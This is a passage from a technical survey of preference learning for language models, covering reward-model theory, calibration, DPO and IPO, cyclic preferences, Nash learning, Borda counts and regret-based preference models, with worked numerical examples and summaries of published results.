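| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The single upset pushes the first feature's weight up to the limit. Without a limit, the weight would become infinite. A greedy policy, which always picks the response with the highest estimated reward, then picks response 1 instead of response 4 and loses one point of true reward. Further comparisons between responses 1 and 2 cannot correct this. Zhu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy's expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n is.

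With 1,000 comparisons, the error of about 2.4 in the gap between responses 2 and 3 is hard to see in the average, because it contributes only about 0.075 to the root-mean-square error. The example is extreme, since few developers would compare such an important pair only once. But a policy in training can easily produce responses unlike any that people have compared, and the rewards for those responses may depend on equally weak evidence.

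Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to be pessimistic. They calculate each policy's expected reward under the least favourable weights that are still plausible given the data, then choose the policy with the highest result. In the example, response 4's lead over response 3 depends on the same weight as response 1's lead over response 2, and n − 1 comparisons have measured that lead. Response 1's lead over response 3 depends on a single comparison, so the pessimistic policy avoids response 1.

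In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the average error of the estimates fell as the data grew, but the greedy policy did not become reliable. The pessimistic policy's loss approached zero. Zhu and colleagues think this justifies penalizing a language model that moves too far from its starting point, as InstructGPT's developers did. But their proof assumes fixed features and a greedy policy, while developers often train the features too and use the penalty to keep the policy from being greedy.

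Zhu and colleagues also compared two ways of learning from rankings. InstructGPT's method of splitting each ranking into pairs approaches the true weights, but maximizing the Plackett-Luce likelihood of the whole ranking is more precise with enough data. In simulations, the advantage was larger for rankings of nine responses than of four. For rewards that are not linear in the weights, their error bound contains a term that does not shrink with more data, which they left as an open problem.

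### Neural networks and the order of responses

Sun and colleagues proved a convergence result for a neural network that calculates rewards from fixed features. They assumed that the true reward varies smoothly with the features and that few compared pairs have probabilities close to 0 or 1. They also required the network to have few nonzero weights, none larger than 1, and training to come close to the lowest possible loss. Under these assumptions, the estimated reward gaps approach the true ones for most pairs. Ignoring logarithms, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to

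n^(−a/2), where a = (1 + α)b / ((1 + α)b + d).

Here b measures how smooth the reward is, α measures how rarely the compared pairs are very unequal, and d is the number of features. With b = 2 and α = 1, halving the bound multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 128 for ten features and by about 10¹⁵¹ for a thousand. The theorem therefore cannot explain why reward models work with realistic amounts of data. Perhaps they work because rewards depend on far fewer directions than there are features. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest that the features of meaningful prompts and responses lie close to a low-dimensional surface.

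The error bound also contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 25 times as large at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. Sun and colleagues therefore advise comparing responses with fairly similar rewards. This conflicts with their argument for cross-prompt comparisons, which relies on making the pairs less equal. Labels for unequal pairs are more often correct but give less information about the size of the reward gap.

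Sun and colleagues argue that the size of reward differences often doesn't matter, because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order to identify the best one. They tried a simpler method that uses a response's features alone to predict whether it won its comparison, and takes the log-odds of winning as the reward. This is similar to ranking players by percentage of games won, which Zermelo considered unfair when opponents differ in strength. The method is less unfair for responses to the same prompt if their opponents are random samples from the same language model.

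The researchers compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, using each reward model to choose the best of 500 responses. The simpler method generally did better, and its performance fell less when labels were noisy. The Bradley-Terry loss did better when fewer than 10 per cent of labels were wrong. Human labels are probably noisier than that, since two of Stiennon and colleagues' labelers disagreed 28 per cent of the time. But a reward model both supplied the labels and judged the responses, so the results might differ with human judges.

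Sun and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for the order of responses is hard to apply to human data because it requires the reward model to agree with more than 85 per cent of the labels. Ouyang and colleagues' models agreed with about 72 per cent.

Ranking the responses correctly is also not enough to find the best policy when there is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the earlier example with rewards of ln 4, ln 2 and 0 and β = 1, squaring the rewards preserves their order but changes the best policy's probabilities from 57, 29 and 14 per cent to 72, 17 and 11 per cent.

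### Calibrating reward gaps

A reward model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often people make each choice. When it gives a response an 80 per cent chance of being preferred, people should prefer that response 80 per cent of the time. An accurate model can be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives the higher-scoring response a 99 per cent chance in every pair, but people prefer that response only 73 per cent of the time. Dividing all the rewards by 4.6 would correct the probabilities without changing the order. Developers can find such a divisor from comparisons kept out of training, but they cannot find the constants for different prompts if every comparison is between responses to the same prompt.

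In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured calibration on RewardBench 2, where a reward model scores four responses to each prompt and should rate the correct one highest. They converted the rewards into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce formula. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for maths and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in maths and precise instruction-following, a small error can ruin the whole response, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness. The test measures confidence in the benchmark's answer rather than how well a model predicts the division in people's preferences. The paper leaves open whether better calibration leads to better policies.

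Thies and colleagues also found that a method which predicted every pair separately was well calibrated for pairs in two data sets of real rankings. Calibration became poor when they converted its predictions into one strength per item (they mention Newman's rule as a possible way to do this). Miscalibration can therefore come from forcing preferences into the Bradley-Terry form, as well as from the choice of when to stop training. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that calibration also varied among five methods of learning rewards from comparisons in simulated control tasks.

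*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) estimates both an average reward and a spread for each response, as in Thurstone's general law. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, since doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every probability unchanged. The paper proposes adding two absolute judgments, such as whether a response is acceptable and whether it is excellent. For example, if the thresholds for these judgments are 0 and 1, a response might have an 84 per cent chance of passing the first and a 50 per cent chance of passing the second. If its reward follows a normal curve, its average is then 1 and its spread about 1.

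If the thresholds mean the same thing for every prompt, these judgments also determine the constants. For the Bradley-Terry model, whose spread is fixed, a single threshold would be enough. But people use the same scale in different ways, which is why Bradley, and later Ziegler and colleagues, preferred comparisons to absolute judgments.

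## Training a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a language model on comparisons without fitting a reward model or having the language model write new responses. The method, DPO, adjusts the language model's own probabilities to maximize the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the comparisons.

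### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO has the same objective as RLHF, including the penalty of weight β for moving away from the starting model ρ. The best policy, derived earlier, is

π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Nobody can calculate Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues therefore solved the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + β · ln Z.

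Z is still unknown, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so β · ln Z cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β · ln(π*(y₁)/ρ(y₁)) − β · ln(π*(y₂)/ρ(y₂))).

Everything on the right is now a probability that a language model can compute. Put the policy π that is being trained in place of π*, and let

h = ln(π(y_w)/ρ(y_w)) − ln(π(y_l)/ρ(y_l)),

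which measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the preferred response y_w and away from the rejected one y_l. The DPO loss for one comparison is

−ln σ(βh).

This is the usual pairwise loss with β · ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) as the reward.

In the earlier example with rewards ln 4, ln 2 and 0 and β = 1, the best policy changes the three probabilities from a third each to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The formula β · ln(π/ρ) then gives rewards of 0.54, −0.15 and −0.85, which are the original rewards minus a constant. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function has exactly one version of this form, as long as ρ gives every response some probability. The policy's probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes the constant for each prompt. This choice of constant is only a convention, so these rewards are no more comparable across prompts than those of an ordinary reward model.

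When β is small, even a modest reward gap requires a very large change in the policy. If people prefer one response to another two times out of three, the reward gap is ln 2 and the loss is lowest at h = (ln 2)/β. With β = 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's must rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the other response's probability stays the same, each word of a hundred-word preferred response must become about 7 per cent more likely. With β = 0.5, their setting for summaries, the ratio must rise by a factor of only 4.

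Each training step raises ln π(y_w) and lowers ln π(y_l) in proportion to β(1 − σ(βh)). The factor 1 − σ(βh) is the actual result minus the expected one, as in Elo's rule, so comparisons the policy already predicts well have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text can degenerate without this weighting.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In the first task, the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the training pairs and supplied the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at any given divergence from the starting model, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Because those scores were the true reward, PPO's shortfall must have come from the optimization.

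The experiment on summarizing Reddit posts used Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, and PPO's did so 57 per cent of the time. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary in 58 per cent of cases. GPT-4 chose it in 47 or 54 per cent, depending on the wording of the instructions. On news articles, which neither policy had been trained on, DPO's win rate against the reference summaries was 36 per cent and PPO's was 26 per cent.

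The dialogue task did not provide a fair comparison with PPO, because Rafailov and colleagues could not get the one PPO model they tried to outperform the base Pythia-2.8B model, from which their DPO training had started. On the same task, DPO did about as well as using a reward model to pick the best of 128 responses, which requires far more computation per answer.

DPO appeared when many groups were struggling to build open versions of RLHF. According to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, researchers didn't find data and settings that worked until about the autumn of 2023, when models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 led to a wave of research on the method.

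### Later comparisons with reward models

More recent evidence mostly favours training through a reward model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites academic, industrial and open-source results in which this approach beat methods that train only on a fixed set of comparisons. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which PPO, with large batches and a few other refinements, consistently beat DPO. The PPO runs of 2023 may therefore have been a weak baseline.

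In theory, training a separate reward model should not help, because it cannot add information to the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. They then looked for the cause of the gap in summarization experiments that used the same optimizer for both methods. Of the hypotheses they considered, they found the least evidence against the idea that judging a summary is easier than writing one, but they do not claim to have proven that this causes the gap. Under this hypothesis, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then needs to consider only the policies that are best under simple rules, while DPO has to learn how to write directly from the same data.

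Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared methods within a single code base on school maths problems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 58.0 per cent of the problems after online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own new answers, 54.4 per cent after imitating correct solutions, and 49.1 per cent after DPO. With 0.5 billion parameters, DPO did slightly better than online learning, at 34.0 per cent against 32.5 per cent. Li did not run online learning on models larger than these. On harder competition problems, five methods scored within 0.54 percentage points of each other. Maths answers are right or wrong, so these results are only indirect evidence about learning human preferences.

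DPO's loss depends on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose a policy starts with a probability of 0.2 for each response and ends with 0.1 for the preferred one and 0.01 for the other. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58, and the remaining 0.29 of probability moves to responses that nobody compared. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) gives this as a likely reason why a model for adjusting sound settings lost its required output format under DPO with a small β. Online learning kept the format in every case, but it explicitly penalized format errors, even in runs with no other penalty.

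### When one response always wins

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If everyone prefers one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model can match this only with an infinite reward gap. The best policy then never produces the losing response, however high the developer sets β to keep the policy close to the starting model.

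Reward models have the same problem, as the previous section showed, and it can arise even when people disagree. If 80 per cent of people prefer a response, three independent judges will all choose it about half the time.

Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is safer in practice because developers stop or restrain the training of the reward model while its rewards are still moderate. Because those rewards are finite, the penalty can still restrain the policy when it is trained on them. In DPO the policy takes the place of the reward model, so there is no later stage in which the penalty could restrain it.

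Training always stops before the limit, and until then β still matters. Suppose two responses start with equal probabilities and training stops when σ(βh) reaches 99 per cent. The policy then writes the winner 99 per cent of the time with β = 1, but only 61 per cent of the time with β = 10. Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* analyses DPO after a finite number of steps because this is closer to how developers train language models. In DPO's own film-review experiment, the classifier's labels never contradicted one another, so the loss had no finite minimum, yet DPO earned high rewards while staying fairly close to the starting model. This result counts against the most pessimistic reading of the objection. The objection does show that β alone no longer determines how far the policy moves, since the length of training matters too.

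### A finite target

Azar and colleagues traced the problem to the use of log-odds. On that scale, raising a response's chance of being preferred from 99 to 99.6 per cent is worth as much as raising it from 50 to 73 per cent. They proposed maximizing the probability itself:

average of P(y beats y′) − β · KL(π, ρ),

where y comes from the policy and y′ from μ, the source of the responses that people compared. They called the method *identity preference optimization* (IPO), because it uses the probability without transforming it. The best policy has the same form as before, but a response's reward is now its win rate against μ. This always lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty keeps its hold.

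For a single comparison, the IPO loss is

(h − 1/(2β))².

DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, while IPO's rises again once h passes 1/(2β). When people disagree about a pair, some comparisons pull IPO's h towards 1/(2β) and others towards −1/(2β). If these are the only two responses and the first wins a share p of the comparisons, IPO's loss is lowest at h = (2p − 1)/(2β). The table shows how much each method then raises the first response's probability relative to the second's when β = 0.1.

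| Share preferring the first response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | unchanged | unchanged |
| 67% | 1,024 times | 5.3 times |
| 90% | 3.5 billion times | 55 times |
| 100% | no limit | 148 times |

Part of the difference between IPO and DPO comes from how they scale β. For nearly even pairs, IPO with β = 0.025 moves the policy as far as DPO with β = 0.1. At that setting, IPO's target for a unanimous pair is to multiply the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the other by about 485 million. This target is still finite, but a small β can make IPO extreme as well.

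Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on artificial problems with a few possible responses. In one, response a beat b and c, and b beat c, once each. Each response is a prime tournament by itself in Zermelo's sense, and DPO put all the probability on a for every β they tried. If the three responses start with equal probabilities, minimizing IPO's loss with β = 1 gives a about 45 per cent, b 32 per cent and c 23 per cent.

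### What IPO assumes instead

IPO does not require preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model, but it measures a response's value by its win rate against μ. Win rates depend on the opponents, which was Zermelo's objection to them. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes the sampling distribution an explicit part of IPO's objective. Suppose two responses have strengths of 100 and 10. If almost all responses from μ have strength 1, the two have win rates of 99 and 91 per cent, and with β = 0.1 IPO favours the first by a factor of 2.2. If μ produces only these two responses, equally often, the factor is about 60. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO's target is the same in both cases.

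The choice of μ affects both methods when the Bradley-Terry model does not hold. In Azar and colleagues' most complex example, the preferences among three of four responses are partly cyclic, and they report that with β = 0.1, DPO favoured response 1 and IPO favoured response 4. This is surprising because Zermelo proved that fitted strengths rank the players of a complete round robin by their points, and his proof carries over to DPO. If both responses in each pair come independently from μ, the rewards that minimize DPO's loss rank the responses by their win rate against μ, as IPO does. The reported difference must come from the comparisons sampled or from incomplete training, not from the objectives.

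Critics have also questioned IPO's fixed target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO pushes a barely better response as hard as a far better one. This is true of a pair that appears only once, but related comparisons with conflicting results can lower the effective target. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target is relative to the starting model. If that model is 1,000 times as likely to write the worse response as the better one, a policy that meets IPO's target for β = 0.1 will still be almost seven times as likely to write the worse one. Whether this is a fault depends on how much one trusts the starting model over a single comparison.

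A more serious problem is that IPO's loss, like DPO's, controls only the ratio between the two responses in a pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that the policy can therefore drift far from the starting model even when every ratio matches its target. Azar and colleagues' appendix gives an example in which μ never produces one of three responses, so the loss does not constrain that response's probability. Their proof of a unique solution requires μ to cover every response that the starting model can write, and no real set of comparisons comes close to doing so.

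*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes HyPO, a remedy that adds back the divergence penalty and estimates it from new responses that the policy generates during training. These responses need no labels, but the method loses some of DPO's simplicity. Other remedies address the infinite gap. Label smoothing, which *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) tests, treats a fixed share of the labels as errors. With a share of 10 per cent, a unanimous pair has the same target as a 90 per cent preference in the table. For β = 0.1, that target is still a 3.5-billion-fold increase, relative to the reference model, in the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* instead proposes fitting a separate reward model and training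 the policy to match its reward gaps. This avoids reinforcement learning but depends on a reliable reward model, so the paper also proposes optimizing for the worst case among several plausible ones.

The choice between DPO and IPO made little difference in Li's maths tests. IPO was 3.2 percentage points ahead with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.5 points behind with 7 billion. Li also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each of 19 alternatives to DPO's loss, including IPO's. None was significantly better than DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons.

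## Cyclic preferences and raters who disagree

DPO and ordinary reward models assign a single number to each response to a prompt. Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two to one. Every response then wins half of its comparisons, so the rewards that satisfy Zermelo's equation (8) are all equal, and the fitted model predicts an even chance for every pair. The loss stays at 0.693 per comparison however many comparisons are collected, while a model with a separate probability for each pair could reach 0.637.

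Irreducibility does not prevent this. A tournament is irreducible whenever a cycle of wins passes through every player, so the strengths here are finite and unique even though they don't help predict who wins.

### How common cycles are

A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does. If one third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. It is less clear whether individuals have cyclic preferences. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, call this a subject of longstanding research. They do not measure how often human judgements of text form cycles, and there is little good evidence on this.

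Cycles also arise by chance. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and compare three equally good responses once per pair, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time. With strengths of 4 : 2 : 1, the chance of a cycle is still 18 per cent. Only repeated comparisons of the same pairs can show that a preference is really cyclic, and data for reward models rarely contain them. With twelve comparisons of each pair, split 8–4, Bradley's test of fit would barely detect the two-to-one cycle.

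Language models that act as judges are easier to study, because researchers can read the probability of each verdict directly. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses these probabilities to count how often a judge's preferences among the outputs of three models violate transitivity. The count is crude because it ignores the size of a violation. If the judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, a 49 per cent chance that A beats C counts the same as a zero per cent chance. According to *ELSPR* (2025), even judges as advanced as GPT-4 violate transitivity often enough to make their verdicts unreliable, and trying six prompt templates brought little improvement. This is a reason to be cautious about labels from such judges, but it does not show that people behave the same way.

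### Models that score pairs

A network that reads both responses and predicts which one people prefer can represent any cycle. But comparing every pair of ten responses takes 45 evaluations instead of ten, and the prediction may depend on which response the network reads first.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each response a list of numbers. In the simplest version the list has two numbers, a and b, and the log-odds that i beats j are

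a_i · b_j − b_i · a_j.

If b is 1 for every response, this reduces to a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If (a, b) are instead the coordinates of three points spaced evenly around a circle, each response beats the next by the same odds, and a radius of about 0.89 gives the two-to-one cycle. Zhang and colleagues prove that longer lists, of 2n numbers, can reproduce any table of log-odds among n responses, though their experiments used lists of at most eight numbers.

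Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four data sets of artificial cycles built from ratings of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley-Terry models were right 50 to 63 per cent of the time. They liken the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, which is a little harsh because a single reward could achieve at most 67 per cent. Any ranking of three responses must get at least one of the three comparisons in a cycle wrong.

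Results on real prompts were less clear. On a standard benchmark for reward models, the gain was 7.4 percentage points for a small model but 1.3 for a larger one. Zhang and colleagues then trained policies with their model and with a Bradley-Terry model, and had GPT-4-turbo compare the policies' responses with its own. In all 12 settings, the policies trained with their model won more often but also wrote longer responses. After a correction for length, the Bradley-Terry policies were ahead in 10 of the 12.

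One can also keep the scores and model only the part of the data they don't fit. In the earlier example for Mosteller's averages, the scores differed from the observed values by 0.1 in each comparison, always in the same direction around the cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses a similar split into transitive and cyclic parts for language models. When the cyclic part is as small as in the Mosteller example, a single reward is a good approximation and much easier to work with.

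### Nash learning from human feedback

If preferences are cyclic, no response is best, so a better model of preferences is not enough: training also needs a different objective. Munos and colleagues treat it as a game in which two policies respond to the same prompt and the response that people prefer wins. They look for the policy π that solves

max over π of [min over π′ of P(π beats π′)].

This is the policy with the highest guaranteed win rate, and two players who both use it are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither can gain by switching. No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half, because an opponent can copy it. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy guarantees exactly one half. In the two-to-one cycle, that policy writes A, B and C equally often. A policy that always wrote A would lose two thirds of its games to one that always wrote C.

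*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first studying this objective in reinforcement learning. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) traces the solution to a voting rule that Peter Fishburn described in 1984, which chooses between the candidates by lottery.

To keep the policy near the starting model ρ, Munos and colleagues penalize both players:

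P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π, ρ) + β · KL(π′, ρ).

This version has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches it by training the policy against a blend of itself and the starting model. For a finite list of responses, they prove that the policy's divergence from the equilibrium after T rounds is at most proportional to 1/T. With many older methods, only the average of the policies converges, so a developer would have to store all the past policies.

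Munos and colleagues tried different blends on the task of summarizing Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 as judge.

| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Wins against the starting model | Wins against an RLHF policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the policy plays itself) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

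Training against a fixed, weak opponent worked badly, while mixing a small share of the starting model into the opponent worked best. Munos and colleagues do not claim to have shown that Nash learning beats RLHF, since the two methods used different kinds of fitted model and they did not tune the settings carefully. Nash learning also takes more computation, because every training step needs two responses and a judgement between them. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in simple self-play (which is equivalent to an online form of IPO) and proposes a more stable version.

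Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium suits a divided population. In their example, three groups of raters produce almost exactly the two-to-one cycle. If the groups make up 30.3, 34.8 and 34.8 per cent of raters, one response has a slightly higher fitted reward than the others, so a policy that only maximizes reward always writes it. A small change in group sizes would make that policy always write a different one. The equilibrium policy writes the three responses 35, 35 and 30 per cent of the time.

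This comparison leaves out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The fitted rewards in the example are only about 0.03, 0 and −0.03. If the penalty's weight β is 0.1 and the starting model produces each response equally often, the best RLHF policy produces them 44, 32 and 24 per cent of the time, so it doesn't switch abruptly either.

Average reward and win rate can rank policies differently even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose three responses have strengths of 9, 2 and 1, and reward is the natural log of strength. A policy that writes the strongest response a third of the time and the weakest otherwise has an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for a policy that always writes the middle one. But the first policy loses to the second in 50.5 per cent of comparisons. If a policy can always write the strongest response, doing so is best by both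 measures.

### Pooled raters and the Borda count

Pooling raters can give a misleading reward even with only two responses, where no cycle is possible. Suppose 60 per cent of raters value A one point more than B, 40 per cent value B ten points more than A, and everyone always picks their favourite. The fitted reward of A is then ln 1.5, or 0.41, higher than that of B, although B is better by 3.4 points on average.

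*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The reward model therefore learns to prefer answers that leave the grants out, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harmful to the students who need the money.

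They prove that pooled comparisons rank responses by their *Borda count*, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule:

Borda count of a = average, over the responses b, of P(a preferred to b).

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a separate reward for each response and, where necessary, a penalty on large rewards. The result closely resembles Zermelo's result for complete round robins, but uses shares of raters instead of points.

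The Borda count uses each rater's ranking but not the size of the differences in benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone's benefit equals the number. From 0.8 up, half the raters get twice the number and the other half get nothing, so the average benefit still equals the number. But the alternative numbered 1 has a Borda count of only 0.55, the same as the alternative numbered 0.45. In their experiment, ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count.

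Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons, because a slight preference and a strong one lead to the same choice. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the simple model's fitted rewards rank the responses by average benefit if raters' deviations from the average are independent between responses and have the same distribution for each. The model fails in the Pell Grant example because raters disagree much more about the grants than about other advice.

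Real raters also choose inconsistently, which gives some information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose the 60 per cent who slightly prefer A choose it only 55 per cent of the time, while the others choose B 99 per cent of the time. A then wins 33 per cent of all comparisons, and the fitted model ranks B above A. Ignoring intensity can be an advantage, since otherwise a small group with extreme preferences could dominate the result.

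### Estimating disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which estimates a range of rewards for each response. One version predicts an average and a spread, then calculates the chance of each choice from Thurstone's general law, assuming no correlations. A second version predicts a probability for each of several fixed reward levels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both on a data set in which some raters were told to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The data given to the reward models did not include which instruction a rater had received. They then had the models score pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The cautious scores in the table use the 1st percentile of a response's range of scores instead of the average.

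| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Reward levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Reward levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

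Without the cautious scores, the new models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did, so the improvement came from penalizing responses on which raters disagree. The method also detected the disagreement. In the version with averages and spreads, differences between responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in reward for the helpfulness labels and 77 per cent for the harmlessness labels, but only 53 per cent for the two combined.

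Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot on these scores, so their effect on its behaviour is uncertain. A developer who knows which instruction each rater received can fit two reward models instead. The distributional method is more useful when nobody has recorded the reason for the disagreement.

### Unanimous and majority preferences

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, judges voting rules by general requirements called axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

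- *Pareto optimality*: if every rater prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards produce that ranking, provided the reward model can represent it.

The second fails even when each response has its own reward. Suppose 51 per cent of raters rank three responses A, B, C, 39 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 10 per cent rank them C, B, A. Majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C. But the win rates of A, B and C are 51, 69.5 and 29.5 per cent, so B gets the highest reward, and the model gives B a 63 per cent chance of beating A. Ranking B first may be the better decision, since 49 per cent of raters put A last and none put B last.

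Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If 40 raters in every 100, all 40 of whom rank A first, pretended to prefer C to B, the win rates of A, B and C would become 51, 49.5 and 49.5 per cent, and A would come first.

Pareto optimality holds when each response has its own reward, but Ge and colleagues prove that it can fail when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features. It also fails in a smaller example than theirs, where two thirds of raters rank the responses below in the order A, B, D, C, and the rest rank them in the order D, C, B, A.

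| Response | Features | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 0.87 |
| B | 1, 1 | 0.53 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01, 0.005 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but for different reasons. The larger group likes both features and gives the second three times as much weight, so D's gain on the second outweighs its loss on the first. The smaller group dislikes the first feature, which D has less of. The fitted weights, about 0.34 and 0.19, are a compromise that matches neither group, and they rank D below C.

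Ge and colleagues prove that Pareto optimality and majority consistency can both fail for a wide range of losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss. Their alternative rule counts how many other responses each response beats by a majority, then fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the response with the highest count among those that some weighted sum of features could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both axioms but requires knowing the majority preference for every pair of responses. Ge and colleagues present their results as theory and do not claim that the rule outperforms RLHF.

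Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the negative result in 2026 to more flexible rewards that are polynomials of limited degree. Pareto optimality holds again if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, but majority consistency still fails. Nasipuri and colleagues allow a small correction to each response's reward during fitting, then keep only the weighted sum for new responses. On a data set of human deliberation, this reduced violations of the axioms by 16 per cent compared with an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit.

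Violations like the one in the table may matter little, because the two responses are nearly identical and their rewards differ by only 0.002. Developers also often train the features together with the weights, which gives a network more flexibility to fit unanimous preferences. Neither point helps when raters disagree about something important, and no axiom can settle whose preference should count more in those cases.

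### Judging decisions by regret

The models so far assume that people compare the total reward of what they see. For the short clips that Christiano and colleagues used, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues doubt this. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), they propose that people judge how good the decisions in a clip were. The *regret* of a clip is the reward lost through its decisions:

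regret = best total achievable from the start − (reward during the clip + best total achievable from its end).

This formula applies when actions have predictable results. The probability of choosing clip 1 is then σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1), so Knox and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry formula and change only the score.

Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has no regret, because the robot can still finish with −5. The second has a regret of 4, because the robot can finish with −9 at best. The regret model therefore predicts that people choose the first clip 98 per cent of the time, which seems much more plausible.

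Comparing clips of equal length by their summed rewards also cannot distinguish a reward function from one that adds two points to every step. With the added points, the robot would gain a point per step instead of losing one, and would do best by never reaching the goal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up, explains that the regret model can identify a suitable reward function where the usual model cannot.

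Knox and colleagues compared the two models on real human choices. The regret model described these choices better, and the reward functions learned with it led to better behaviour. They had not yet tried it with deep neural networks, and calculating regret requires knowing the best achievable total from each situation, which is hard to work out.

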